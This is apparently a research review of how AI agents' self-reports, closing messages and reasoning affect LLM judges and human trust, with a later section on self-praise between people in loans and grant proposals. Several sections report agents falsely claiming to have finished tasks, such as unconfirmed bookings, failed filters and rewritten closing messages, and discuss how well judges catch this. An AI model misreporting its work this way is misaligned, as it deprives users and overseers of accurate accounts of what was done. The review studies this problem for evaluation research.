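The judges ignored the messages even though they often missed faults in code. In a larger set of patches from 35 agents, judged without any messages, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash each accepted about 66% of the typical agent's wrong patches, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. Some of those patches may have been acceptable. When GPT-5.5 reviewed 175 that had failed the tests but that most of the judges had accepted, it disagreed with the tests about 41 of them. Even so, the judges clearly missed many faults. Because they still ignored the messages, the result counts against the idea, suggested by the results on programs, that judges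 rely on self-descriptions whenever they can't check the work well.

The patches themselves swayed the judges more than the messages did. Without seeing any message, the judges accepted wrong patches from the more successful half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the other half, after allowing for differences in the bugs. Stronger agents' wrong patches may look more like good code, but Li's comparison can't establish the reason.

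Li's experiment used whatever closing messages the agents had written, so it tested ordinary messages rather than deliberate self-praise. An average effect near zero could also hide opposite effects for different agents. Li found a hint of this with the Gemini judge (p = 0.03) but not with the other two, and treats it as exploratory.

### When agents falsely report success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about judges. It studied what Advani calls "false success", in which an agent claims to have finished a task but the records show otherwise. Most of the evidence comes from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and telecoms companies. The benchmark checks the final state of a database to decide whether the agent succeeded.

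Advani sorted 1,730 failed conversations by the wording of the closing message. The agent claimed success in 616, admitted it couldn't do the task or handed the customer over in 753, and was unclear in the rest. A person who checked 200 of the clear cases agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

Five judges then assessed about 300 conversations, including successes and both types of failure. Each judge produced a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence rating for that verdict. Advani converted these into a suspicion score.

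The results use *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the judge is more suspicious of a randomly chosen false success than of a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5, a perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that tends to get the order backwards scores below 0.5.

| Judge | Full conversation | Closing message removed | All the agent's messages removed |
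|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 |
| Mean | 0.529 | 0.560 | 0.545 |

No judge scored above 0.65 under any instructions. Asking for a step-by-step review didn't change that, and neither did giving three of the judges the benchmark's own task specification, including the expected actions.

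The judges' main difficulty seems to have been working out from the tool calls whether the task was complete. Advani's explanation is that they take confident closing language as evidence of completion, but removing the closing message raised the average AUROC by only 0.03, and the judges did almost as badly when they saw none of the agent's messages. With about 95 false successes and 105 real ones, each figure in the table has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so most of the differences between columns could be chance.

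The conversations did contain useful clues. A simple classifier trained on word patterns in the closing messages scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When tested on a random sample of conversations, a version trained on everything except the closing message did almost as well as one trained on the message alone. But the classifiers learned from labeled examples, and their scores fell to 0.70 or below when they were trained on airline conversations and tested on shop conversations, or the reverse. Advani also shortened tool results to 300 characters when preparing text for the classifiers. If the judges read the same shortened text, they may have lacked some evidence they needed.

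### Are honest failures rated worse than false successes?

Advani also compared false successes with honest failures. In every combination of judge and instructions, the AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30, so the judge was more suspicious of the false success than of the honest failure in at most 30% of pairs.

Advani overstates this by describing it as getting the truth backwards. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed the task, and in both cases the agent had failed. An agent's statement that it couldn't process a refund is good evidence that it didn't. A sensible judge should be more certain about that failure than about one it has to discover from the tool calls.

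The ranking is still a problem if someone uses the scores to compare agents. If two agents fail the same task and only one admits it, the one that falsely reports success will usually get the better score. The false claim may not have persuaded the judge, because the other agent's admission could have produced the same gap by making its failure obvious.

The same issue affects Advani's second benchmark, AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps for email, shopping and payments. The judges saw lists of the agents' software calls, with no closing messages, and their best AUROC was 0.54. But every run in that comparison had failed, and the judges were again asked whether the agent had completed the task, so a judge that correctly and confidently answered "no" every time would have scored 0.5. The result therefore isn't evidence that judges accept false successes.

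A small experiment in the paper's appendix bears more directly on self-description. Advani took 50 honest failures and had GPT-4o rewrite only the closing message so that it claimed success. In one example, a message saying that a refund needed manual approval became one saying that the refund had gone through. Among the 45 conversations that originally included an explicit admission of failure, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11, or 24%. With so few conversations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 39%.

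The rewriting added a false claim that the work was complete and removed a true admission. Advani had no version with a neutral closing message, which would have separated the two effects.

### Reasoning as a source of error

Many checkers also read the agent's reasoning. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a test of judges for agents that use websites, describes an agent that repeatedly failed to apply a filter, then stated in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim in its explanation and passed the run. *R2E-Gym* (2025) similarly found that models trained to assess coding agents without running the code relied heavily on the agents' thoughts, even though the patch alone determines whether the bug is fixed.

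In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), confident reasoning raised the success rates reported by two judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, about 20 points above the true rates.

Showing judges an agent's ordinary reasoning may do no harm, however. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 runs by agents operating phone apps, with human verdicts on each. They gave judges three screenshots from each run, with or without the agent's reasoning. Including the reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.3% to 88.9% and left Qwen2.5-VL-72B's at 84.0%. Overall accuracy could hide a rise in false acceptance, but these results show no sign of a large loss. Giving judges 48 screenshots instead of only the last one raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points, depending on the judge.

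Some judges do notice when an agent's account doesn't match its actions. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that its judge could generally identify tasks that an agent claimed to have completed but, according to its tool calls, had not. In one run, the agent told the user that a flight booking was complete without verifying the confirmation. It had also entered both flights as "confirmed" in the user's calendar, where the user might rely on the unsupported claim. The judge marked the task as failed. The study doesn't give an accuracy rate for such cases, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments.

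### Why the results differ

Li added a message where there had been none, whereas Advani's rewriting replaced an admission of failure with a false claim. A coding agent that submits a patch has already implied that it considers the job finished, so a message saying so may give the judge little new information. An admission of failure is much more informative, so removing it should affect the verdict. Both results could therefore be right for the same judge.

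It may also matter that the two experiments that found little or no effect, on patches and phone apps, used text the agents had produced in the normal course of their work. Such text is sometimes accurate and useful, which could offset the cases where it misleads, whereas Advani's rewritten messages were always false. A particular false report could therefore still do a lot of harm, even though ordinary reports were found to do little on average.

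Access to the work also explains some of the disagreement. A patch is the finished product, and Li's judges could read all of it. In customer service, the judge must infer the final state of a database from a long series of calls, and one missing call can mean failure, as in the T-shirt case. Mohammadi's experiment shows how large the effect of access can be, although the reply-only and step-by-step judges also had different instructions. In a follow-up, the same model saw every step but was told to assess only the reply. On faults that left the reply unchanged, its discrimination was 69 points, compared with 100 when it was told to check each step. Most of the improvement therefore came from seeing the steps, and the rest from the instructions.

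But access can't be the whole explanation. Li's judges had each complete patch and still accepted many wrong ones, while the closing message made no detectable difference.

The strength of the judge affects its accuracy. In Mohammadi's test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model flagged every correct run as faulty. Wang, Gu and colleagues found that, in the cases nearly all of their judging methods got wrong, judges based on GPT-5-mini mostly rejected successful runs, while those based on Qwen2.5-VL-72B nearly always accepted failed ones.

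It is less clear that stronger judges are harder to sway. Li's judges were mostly newer than Advani's, but age can't explain why GPT-5 mini showed no effect in Li's experiment while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed about a quarter of its verdicts in Advani's, because GPT-5 mini came out slightly earlier.

Newer models can also do badly on customer-service conversations. Li gave four judges full conversations, including the tool calls and results, from tau-bench, the predecessor of Advani's benchmark. The table shows each judge's discrimination between successful and failed conversations. For a judge that answers only yes or no, the AUROC is (1 + discrimination) / 2, with discrimination expressed as a fraction, so the results can be put on roughly the same scale as Advani's.

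| Judge | Discrimination | Equivalent AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 points | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24 points | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 points | 0.62 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 14 points | 0.57 |

Only Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly better than the judges in Advani's study, and the comparison favors the newer models, because the agents in some of Li's failed conversations presumably admitted the failure, which made it easy to spot. GPT-6 Sol did badly partly because it was stricter than the benchmark. It rejected many successful conversations because the agent had broken a rule against calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn, which the benchmark's database check ignores. Those rejections have nothing to do with self-description, so a low score on such a test is poor evidence that agents' claims have fooled the judge.

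The last possible explanation is that reasoning sways judges more than closing messages do. This is plausible because reasoning accompanies every step and can give the judge an interpretation of an unclear screenshot before it forms its own, while a closing message comes after the evidence. But no experiment here compared the two with the same judge and tasks. The results on reasoning come mainly from websites and phone apps, where judges interpret screenshots, while Li's judges read code. The difference could therefore be due to the kind of evidence rather than the kind of self-description.

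An experiment could separate these explanations by giving one set of judges the same runs with no closing message, a neutral one, an honest admission or a false claim of success. The judges would see the full record of actions in only half of the cases. Showing them the agent's reasoning for some of the runs would then test whether the reasoning has a separate effect.

### Telling the checker what to compare

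Better instructions can help a strong judge use the evidence it has. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra check coding agents' reports against the complete record of the work. They compared a plain request to find any unfaithful claims with more detailed instructions to pick out each checkable claim, compare it with the record and look for known types of misreporting, such as crediting a passing test to the wrong version of the code.

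| | Plain request | Detailed procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 60% | 87% |
| Flagged claims that were really unfaithful | 79% | 91% |

The test covered 2,356 claims in 409 reports, so the improvement is well established for this model and this kind of work. Unlike some of the warnings given to judges in earlier experiments, the detailed procedure caught more unfaithful claims without making the model more suspicious of everything. In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. The detailed procedure caught the mismatch, while the plain one found nothing clearly wrong.

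The detailed check sometimes required too much proof. In one case, it flagged an agent's claim that an installation command had created a particular file, because the agent had not confirmed afterward that the file was there. But the record showed that the file had been missing beforehand and that the command had succeeded, and the command normally creates that file.

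## Do people rate an AI system higher when it presents itself as honest, caring or competent?

In a 2023 experiment, people rated a chatbot's advice higher after reading an introduction that said it cared about them. In a 2020 experiment, people were less keen to keep using a chatbot after an introduction described it as highly skilled. The experimenters wrote both introductions, so neither result is strictly about a system describing itself. Other experiments are even further from testing self-praise, because they varied a chatbot's tone, its actual skill or how sure it sounded.

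The results depend as much on what the experimenters measured as on what they changed. Someone with a sore neck might trust a chatbot, think its answer about posture is good, or do the stretches it suggests. *Why we believe chatbots* defines trust as a user's willingness to accept and act on a chatbot's output without checking it, and reliance as the behavior that expresses this attitude. The trust people report can differ from whether they follow the advice. Reliance on wrong advice is the closest human equivalent of a model judge's false acceptance, but few of these experiments measured it.

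### Being told that a chatbot cares

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues had people talk to a mental health chatbot and then rate it. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 people took part and the conversations lasted about half an hour. Beforehand, one group read that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about the user's well-being, and a third that it would try to deceive them. About half the participants used a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the rest used ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

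The table shows average agreement with three statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Chatbot | Statement | Told "no motives" | Told "manipulative" | Told "caring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | It is trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 |
| GPT-3 | It is empathetic | 4.15 | 3.88 | 5.24 |
| GPT-3 | It gave effective mental health advice | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 |
| ELIZA | It is trustworthy | 1.88 | 2.02 | 1.83 |
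| ELIZA | It is empathetic | 1.49 | 1.62 | 1.96 |
| ELIZA | It gave effective mental health advice | 1.24 | 1.09 | 1.26 |

The comparison between the "caring" and "no motives" groups is the most relevant to self-praise. With GPT-3, the "caring" group rated the advice 0.9 points higher than the "no motives" group. If the groups were about equal in size, a difference that large would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ .025). Trust was also 0.5 points higher, but that difference is less certain (p ≈ .10). The overall result for trust was significant in large part because the "manipulative" group gave low ratings.

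The advice may also have differed between the groups. People who believed the chatbot was caring wrote to it more positively, and GPT-3 replied more positively in turn. Some of the higher ratings could therefore reflect a better conversation. Showing every group the same answers would settle this, but it would remove the back-and-forth of ordinary use.

The introduction had no detectable effect on ratings of ELIZA, even though those ratings had plenty of room to rise. Participants strongly agreed that ELIZA often said things that made no sense, so a kind introduction apparently couldn't compensate for visibly bad answers.

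People were more willing to believe that the chatbot had good motives than bad ones. In the caring group, 88% believed what they had read, compared with 44% in the manipulative group. Participants' experience with the chatbot may explain part of this gap, since it had no instructions to deceive anyone and most conversations would have given no sign of malice.

### Promising skill

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, found the opposite pattern for competence. In their first study, 140 people planned a holiday with what they thought was a chatbot. Most had read an introduction saying the bot was "modeled after" someone. A trained professional travel assistant or a shrewd travel executive suggested high competence, while a toddler or an inexperienced teenager suggested low competence. A control group read no such description.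 Trained customer-support workers secretly wrote the replies without knowing which introduction each participant had seen.

| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Low-competence description | High-competence description |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before the conversation | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after the conversation | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using the service | 4.25 | 3.42 |

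The high-competence description raised expectations but lowered later ratings. Khadpe and colleagues explain this by *contrast*, the tendency to judge an experience against what one expected. The replies came from the same people with the same information, but a "toddler" that can compare flights is impressive, while a "trained professional" that has no information about something outside its database is disappointing.

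In a separate study, people who had not yet used the systems were more drawn to those described as competent and warm. Self-praise may therefore attract new users but make them harder to please. Someone who sees a single answer and can't check it is more like a new user, so ratings given after use don't rule out a benefit from self-praise in one-off comparisons.

Descriptions that people associated with warmth, such as "toddler" and "trained professional travel assistant", made participants more willing to cooperate with the bot, so warmth did not backfire in the same way. This may be because people can spot a false promise of skill in conversation much more easily than a false promise of care. The two experiments differed in too many other ways to confirm this.

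A professional title alone may have very little effect on ratings. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* found that calling a source of health advice an "AI nurse" instead of ChatGPT made no detectable difference to how competent or well-meaning people thought it was. Ratings of the AI nurse and a human nurse differed clearly in the same analysis, so the ratings did depend on the source. But a title only implies expertise, and an explicit claim might have a stronger effect.

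### Competence that users can see

Competence had a larger effect on trust in an experiment where the chatbot showed its competence instead of claiming it. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) recruited 115 people, mostly young adults, to talk to a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, hidden instructions set the chatbot's warmth and competence each to a minimal, medium or maximal level. Each of these people talked to the chatbot in all nine combinations and rated it after every two exchanges.

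| Change in the chatbot | Change in trust, on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|
| Competence, minimal to medium | +1.97 |
| Competence, minimal to maximal | +2.31 |
| Warmth, minimal to medium | +0.54 |
| Warmth, minimal to maximal | +0.60 |

The paper gives effect sizes of d = 0.62 and d = 0.72 for the two competence comparisons. These match the t statistic divided by the square root of its degrees of freedom. By the same formula, the warmth effects would be only about 0.17 and 0.19. The usual d divides the difference by the standard deviation of the ratings, so the changes in points are easier to interpret than the paper's d values.

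The instructions defined competence as traits such as intelligence, efficiency, skill and confidence, but did not require the chatbot to say anything about its own ability. Participants also found the most competent version 3.0 points more useful than the least competent one and 2.2 points less frustrating, so they probably had good reason to trust it more. The result doesn't suggest that a chatbot would gain two points of trust by calling itself an expert. Because confidence was part of the definition, there is also no way to separate the effect of skill from that of assertiveness.

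Raising the chatbot's warmth from minimal to medium also made it seem 0.4 points more competent, and raising its competence by the same step made it seem 1.1 points warmer. A friendly self-description might therefore raise competence ratings even if it never mentions competence. However, the instructions could have changed the content of the answers as well as their tone, and nobody checked whether the warmer answers were better.

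The other 57 participants interacted with chatbots that had different levels of empathy. Trust rose by about half a point when the chatbot showed more understanding of the user's perspective. Instructing the chatbot to share the user's feelings made it seem more human but had no detectable effect on trust. This is some reason to doubt that saying "I feel your pain" would make people believe an answer, although the instructions affected the chatbot's whole manner rather than one sentence.

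### Warmth when the arguments stay the same

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, controlled the content more tightly. They gave 407 people in the United Kingdom a scenario in which experts advised a fictional city to set aside money for the risks of its flood barrier project, at the expense of other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which used the same prepared counterarguments with everyone, and answered both questions again.

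The assistant was either neutral or warm, and either personalised or not. The warm version greeted participants, praised their questions and used emojis. The personalised version mentioned their work, studies or hobbies and drew analogies from them. Neither version described its own virtues.

Yazan and colleagues measured persuasion as the drop in a person's confidence in the experts from before the conversation to after it, so a fall from 70 to 60 scored 10. The table also shows how many people who first approved the budget later rejected it, and average scores on a trust scale covering the assistant's honesty, lack of bias and integrity.

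| Assistant | Fall in confidence in the experts | Approvers who switched to rejection | Trust in its honesty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not personalised | 11.5 points | 60% | 5.09 |
| Personalised only | 4.4 points | 54% | 4.80 |
| Warm only | 4.0 points | 58% | 4.87 |
| Warm and personalised | 8.2 points | 56% | 4.79 |

Warmth did not make the assistant seem more honest. The estimated effect was −0.07 points (95% confidence interval about −0.33 to +0.19), so a rise as large as the half point in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment is unlikely here. The two results are compatible because Kadambi and colleagues found a gain from minimal to medium warmth but none from medium to maximal, and Yazan and colleagues' neutral assistant already scored 4.5 out of 7 for warmth. Warmth may therefore increase trust in a chatbot only up to a moderate level.

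Adding either cue alone reduced persuasion by about 7.6 points after adjusting for participants' characteristics. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade, and that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent. Personalisation also added about 21 words per answer, including analogies unrelated to the budget, which they suggest may have diluted the argument. They suggest the two cues did less harm together because personal references suit a friendly assistant but seem odd from a neutral one. The experiment tested none of these explanations.

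The four averages may overstate how much the two cues weakened persuasion, because both reductions are measured against the same 102 people, who used the neutral, unpersonalised assistant. If that group happened to be persuaded unusually strongly, both cues would appear to weaken persuasion even if neither did. Averaged over both settings of the other cue, neither cue had a detectable effect, though the interaction between them was significant (p = .014).

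Decisions hardly differed between the assistants. Overall, 57% of those who had approved the budget switched to rejecting it, while only 9.5% moved the other way. So people were quite willing to side with the assistant against the experts even when it showed no warmth and made no personal references. This was not necessarily a mistake, because the scenario had no right answer.

Other research on compliments gives mixed results. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) found that chatbots that complimented the user lost trust if they also adapted their opinions to match the user's, while neutral chatbots gained trust by adapting. That fits the idea that praise can arouse suspicion. But *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that flattery in a model's opening message was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of persuading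 someone who disagreed. The study did not assign flattery at random, so something else about those conversations could explain the link. Neither result may apply to chatbots that praise themselves, because self-praise doesn't give the user the pleasure of being flattered.

### Sounding sure and admitting doubt

In 2023, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo reported that crowdworkers checking answers for factual errors judged assertively worded answers to be more accurate than they were. This was an early warning about using human ratings to evaluate and train models, because the raters missed errors they were looking for. The study concerned assertive wording, not a system's claims about its own ability.

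When an AI system admits doubt, it is often describing itself, and this can lower people's trust in it. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which participants answered medical questions using a search engine based on a language model. When the search engine expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants trusted it less, agreed less with its answers, and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. This hints that a statement about the speaker influences people more than the same doubt about the subject, but one significant result and one non-significant result don't establish that the two wordings differ in effect.

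Lower agreement with an AI is useful only if people mainly reject more of its wrong answers. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people received an AI's suggestions first without its confidence level and then with it. When they saw the confidence level, they followed more of the right suggestions and fewer of the wrong ones. Showing the confidence level can only help in this way if it tends to be higher when the system is right.

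The benefits of showing uncertainty may also depend on how the system presents it. *Missing Pieces* (2024) tested several ways of presenting uncertainty in a decision aid for gig drivers and found no significant differences in trust. Drivers' willingness to keep relying on the tool was related to how accurate they thought its estimates had been. Once the analysis included perceived accuracy, trust scores did not help predict reliance.

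A system can also gain credibility by admitting a mistake. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a social chatbot made an error, and then the chatbot, an expert or a webpage corrected it. People found the chatbot more credible when it corrected itself, but the size of this advantage is quite uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals running from roughly 0.2 to 1.4 points. Some participants took the correction as a sign of honesty and the original error as a good-faith mistake.

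In that experiment, the chatbot earned a reputation for honesty by admitting a mistake, without claiming to be honest. But the experiment compared this with a mistake that someone else exposed, so it doesn't show that a chatbot that admits a mistake does better than one that made no mistake, or one whose mistake nobody notices. A system optimized only for high ratings could still gain by not disclosing its mistakes.

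### When people can check the answer

Jones and colleagues tested how people respond to wrong advice when they later learn the truth. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser, usually a language model, argued for whichever answer the experimenters assigned. None of the experiments varied how the adviser described itself.

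The third of the four experiments measured reliance on wrong advice most directly. In the first four conversations, a model argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the participant had given confidently. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many accepted the wrong answer in the fifth conversation.

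| The model's earlier advice | Participants who learned the right answers | Participants who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, participants did not detectably rely less on a model that had always been wrong (p = .35). With feedback, they learned to resist it. But feedback did little to protect them when a model gave four right answers and then a wrong one, and the model's good record made the wrong answer more persuasive.

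In the final questionnaire, even participants without feedback rated the model's deceptiveness differently depending on its accuracy. But their reliance on its final answer did not vary with accuracy, so a study that asked only about honesty would have overestimated how well they protected themselves.

Prior knowledge made people somewhat harder to mislead. In an analysis across all four experiments, the predicted chance that a model would talk someone out of a right answer was 82% if that person was 50% confident and 60% if they were 90% confident. Even 60% is high, but the model had clear instructions to persuade, and the experimenters had chosen questions that many people get wrong.

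People sometimes use what they know only when something makes them stop and think. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) studied community health workers in India and measured their trust in correct and incorrect advice separately. In the clearer cases, the odds of trusting advice were nearly four times as high when it was correct. Workers who used a chatbot that presented itself as coming from the health department became better at telling good advice from bad. They said that its unfamiliar interface made them pause and compare the advice with what they knew.

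*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which users tended to trust output with references, even when the references were fabricated or irrelevant. Trust typically declined when users looked the references up and found them inaccurate.

These results, and the fact that kind introductions did not help ELIZA, suggest that self-praise would have less influence on people who can check the answer and do so. None of the experiments tested this directly by giving only some participants the means to check self-praising answers.

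### Do people and model judges respond to the same cues?

There are some similarities, but they come from separate experiments with different tasks.

| Cue | People | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Implied expertise | "AI nurse" did no better than "ChatGPT" | A comment implying an expert author had little effect on verdicts about code |
| Care | A caring introduction raised ratings of advice, but warm wording did not raise trust in an already friendly assistant | Claims of care and clarity slightly raised marks for faulty mathematics |
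| Assertive wording | Crowdworkers underestimated factual errors | Small and specialised judges were often misled, and the strongest much less |
| Stated doubt | People agreed less with the answers | Llama-3-8B rejected many more answers, including right ones |
| References | Fabricated ones could raise trust | Fabricated ones went with many wrong choices, even by a strong judge |

The similarity on expertise rests on two null results about implied expertise, and neither experiment had an AI system state its qualifications. The similarity is still interesting because claiming to be an expert seems the most obvious way to impress a judge.

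The evidence on how appeals to authority affect people is less consistent than the table suggests. In the conversations Jones and colleagues studied, a model that appealed to authority had about half the odds of persuading someone who disagreed than one that did not. The link was no longer significant when the analysis included the other persuasion strategies, so it may reflect the kind of argument in which models cite authorities.

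Human and model judges are more likely to differ after repeated use. People carry expectations from one conversation to the next, so a system that promises too much can disappoint them, as in Khadpe and colleagues' experiment. Feedback can also teach them to discount its advice. A model judge that grades each answer in a separate call could give a system's hundredth claim of excellent work as much credit as its first, even if the previous 99 were false.

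## When does self-praise work between people, and when does it backfire?

People who praise themselves tend to do better when they apply for loans, grants or jobs, where the audience has limited information about them. In casual settings, self-promotion seems to make people less likeable without making them seem more able. People respond worst when a speaker claims to be better than others. When listeners discover an error, a confident speaker loses more credibility than a hesitant one.

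### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if it takes no money or effort to send and nobody can verify it, so the sender can lie without penalty. Statements that have to be true, such as a disclosure that an auditor will certainly check, are at the other extreme. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats the two as ends of a continuum, and most self-praise is close to cheap talk.

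*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much cheap talk can convey when the speaker knows more than the listener and the listener's decision affects them both. If their interests coincide, the speaker can tell the exact truth and be believed. If their interests differ even slightly, the speaker can credibly convey only a range in which the truth lies. If their interests differ too much, the speaker can't credibly convey anything.

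Suppose the quality of a builder's work is somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the builder wants the client's estimate to be 0.1 above the truth. The client can't trust an exact figure, because the builder would inflate it, but can trust the builder to say whether the quality is below or above 0.3. The client then estimates the middle of the stated range, 0.15 or 0.65. A builder whose quality is exactly 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4, halfway between the two, and so has no preference. Better builders prefer the higher estimate and worse builders the lower one, so they all tell the truth. If builders wanted an estimate 0.25 or more above the truth, the client could believe nothing they said.

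Self-praise is usually even less informative, because the speaker wants the best possible rating however good the work is. Good and bad builders then have the same reason to say "my work is excellent", so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the client should ignore the claim.

A *costly signal*, such as a builder's guarantee of free repairs, can be informative because it costs a bad builder more than a good one. Suppose the guarantee brings in extra business worth $2,000, and a repair costs $10,000. A careful builder with a 5% chance of having to make the repair expects to pay $500, so the guarantee is worthwhile. A careless builder with a 40% chance expects to pay $4,000 and won't offer it. A glossy brochure, however expensive, costs both builders the same, so it doesn't help the client tell them apart.

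Punishment can make an ordinary claim work in a similar way. If a false claim wins a builder a $1,000 contract but costs the builder $5,000 when a client exposes it, lying pays only if the chance of exposure is below 20%. An honest builder can make the same claim without that risk if the checks are reliable.

This reasoning assumes that people lie whenever it benefits them and that listeners know it. But some people avoid lying even when they could get away with it, which makes their claims more informative than the theory predicts. Listeners may also believe more than they should.

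### Borrowers who call themselves trustworthy

Prosper, an American website where strangers lend each other money, let borrowers write anything they liked about themselves. Herzenstein, Sonenshein and Dholakia (2011), in *Tell Me a Good Story and I May Lend You Money*, studied 1,493 loan requests from June 2006 and June 2007. Lenders could see a credit grade based on verified records but could not verify the borrower's own text. Research assistants recorded which of six self-descriptions each text contained.

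Borrowers who called themselves trustworthy attracted offers averaging 121% of the amount they requested, compared with 82% for those who did not. (Offers could exceed the request, and the competition then lowered the interest rate.) The averages were 125% for borrowers who called themselves successful and 101% for those who did not. Both claims were still associated with more funding after Herzenstein and colleagues controlled for credit grade, loan terms and demographics. Calling oneself hardworking had no detectable effect.

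| Self-description | Share of requests | Link with funding | Link with repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 61.8% | More funding | Early repayment more likely than on-time payment |
| Successful | 19.6% | More funding | None found |
| Hardworking | 25.7% | None found | None found |
| Moral | 15.4% | None found | On-time payment more likely than default |
| In economic hardship | 25.0% | None found | Default more likely than early repayment |
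| Religious | 5.7% | Possibly less (p = .07) | None found |

Lenders seem to have rewarded some of the wrong claims. Borrowers who described themselves as successful attracted more money, but the description didn't predict repayment. Those who made a virtue claim, such as "In reality, I am an honest, decent person", attracted no extra money, yet they had about twice the odds of paying on time rather than defaulting. Herzenstein and colleagues suggest that people who publicly claim to be moral may then try to live up to the claim. The link between virtue claims and repayment comes from one of many comparisons among only 728 funded loans, so it needs to be replicated before lenders rely on it.

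Borrowers who made more claims also defaulted more often. Of the 90 funded borrowers who made none of the six claims, 12.2% had defaulted after two years, compared with 28.8% of the 52 who made four or more. But borrowers with worse credit grades tended to make more claims, and the link was much weaker after controlling for this and other differences. With those controls, making more claims was only weakly linked to defaulting rather than paying late (p ≈ .08), and the paper reports no significant link to defaulting rather than paying on time. The difference in default rates is therefore not good evidence that claiming many virtues is itself a warning sign.

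The study can't show that the claims caused the extra funding. Borrowers who call themselves trustworthy may also write more clearly or explain their finances better, and lenders may have responded to that. Testing whether the claims themselves had an effect would require an experiment that adds them to otherwise identical requests.

Data like these can show whether a claim predicts repayment without establishing a cause, because a lender only needs to know whether people who make the claim repay more often. However, repayment records exist only for funded loans. If calling themselves trustworthy helped some weaker borrowers get loans, the funded borrowers who made the claim would include more weak ones, and the claim would look less informative than it was among all applicants.

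Specific information seems to help borrowers too. In *Peer to Peer Lending*, Larrimore, Jiang and colleagues analysed more than 200,000 loan requests and found that those with concrete descriptions and quantitative words, probably about the borrower's finances, were more likely to be funded. This is also only a correlation, and borrowers who give figures may have better finances.

### Promotional words in grant applications

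In *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 139 promotional words appeared in funded and rejected research proposals. The largest set was 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder. The typical proposal used about one such word in every hundred.

Each additional percentage point of promotional words was associated with 46% higher odds of funding, after controlling for the applicant's publications, previous grants, age and gender, among other things. A proposal with the typical 1% of promotional words had an estimated 14.8% chance of success, so one with 2% would have about a 20% chance. Peng and colleagues found a similar association in 3,210 applications to two American government funders from researchers at one university.

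The study measured a promotional style that is broader than self-praise. Many of the words on its list do praise the project or the team, such as "groundbreaking" and "renowned". But the list also includes "unmet" and "devastating", which usually describe the problem, and words like "first" and "international", which can be factual.

Promotional language may reflect a proposal's novelty. Applications with more promotional words cited more unusual combinations of earlier research, a common measure of novelty. But novelty was not associated with funding, so it can't easily explain why those applications did better.

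Funded projects whose proposals used more promotional words also published in journals with higher impact factors. The estimated average impact factor was 6.9 when promotional words made up 1% of the proposal and 8.6 when they made up 2%. The praise may have been deserved, or the same scientists may have written promotional papers and journal editors may have liked the style as much as the funders had. Impact factors can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because they describe the journal rather than the paper.

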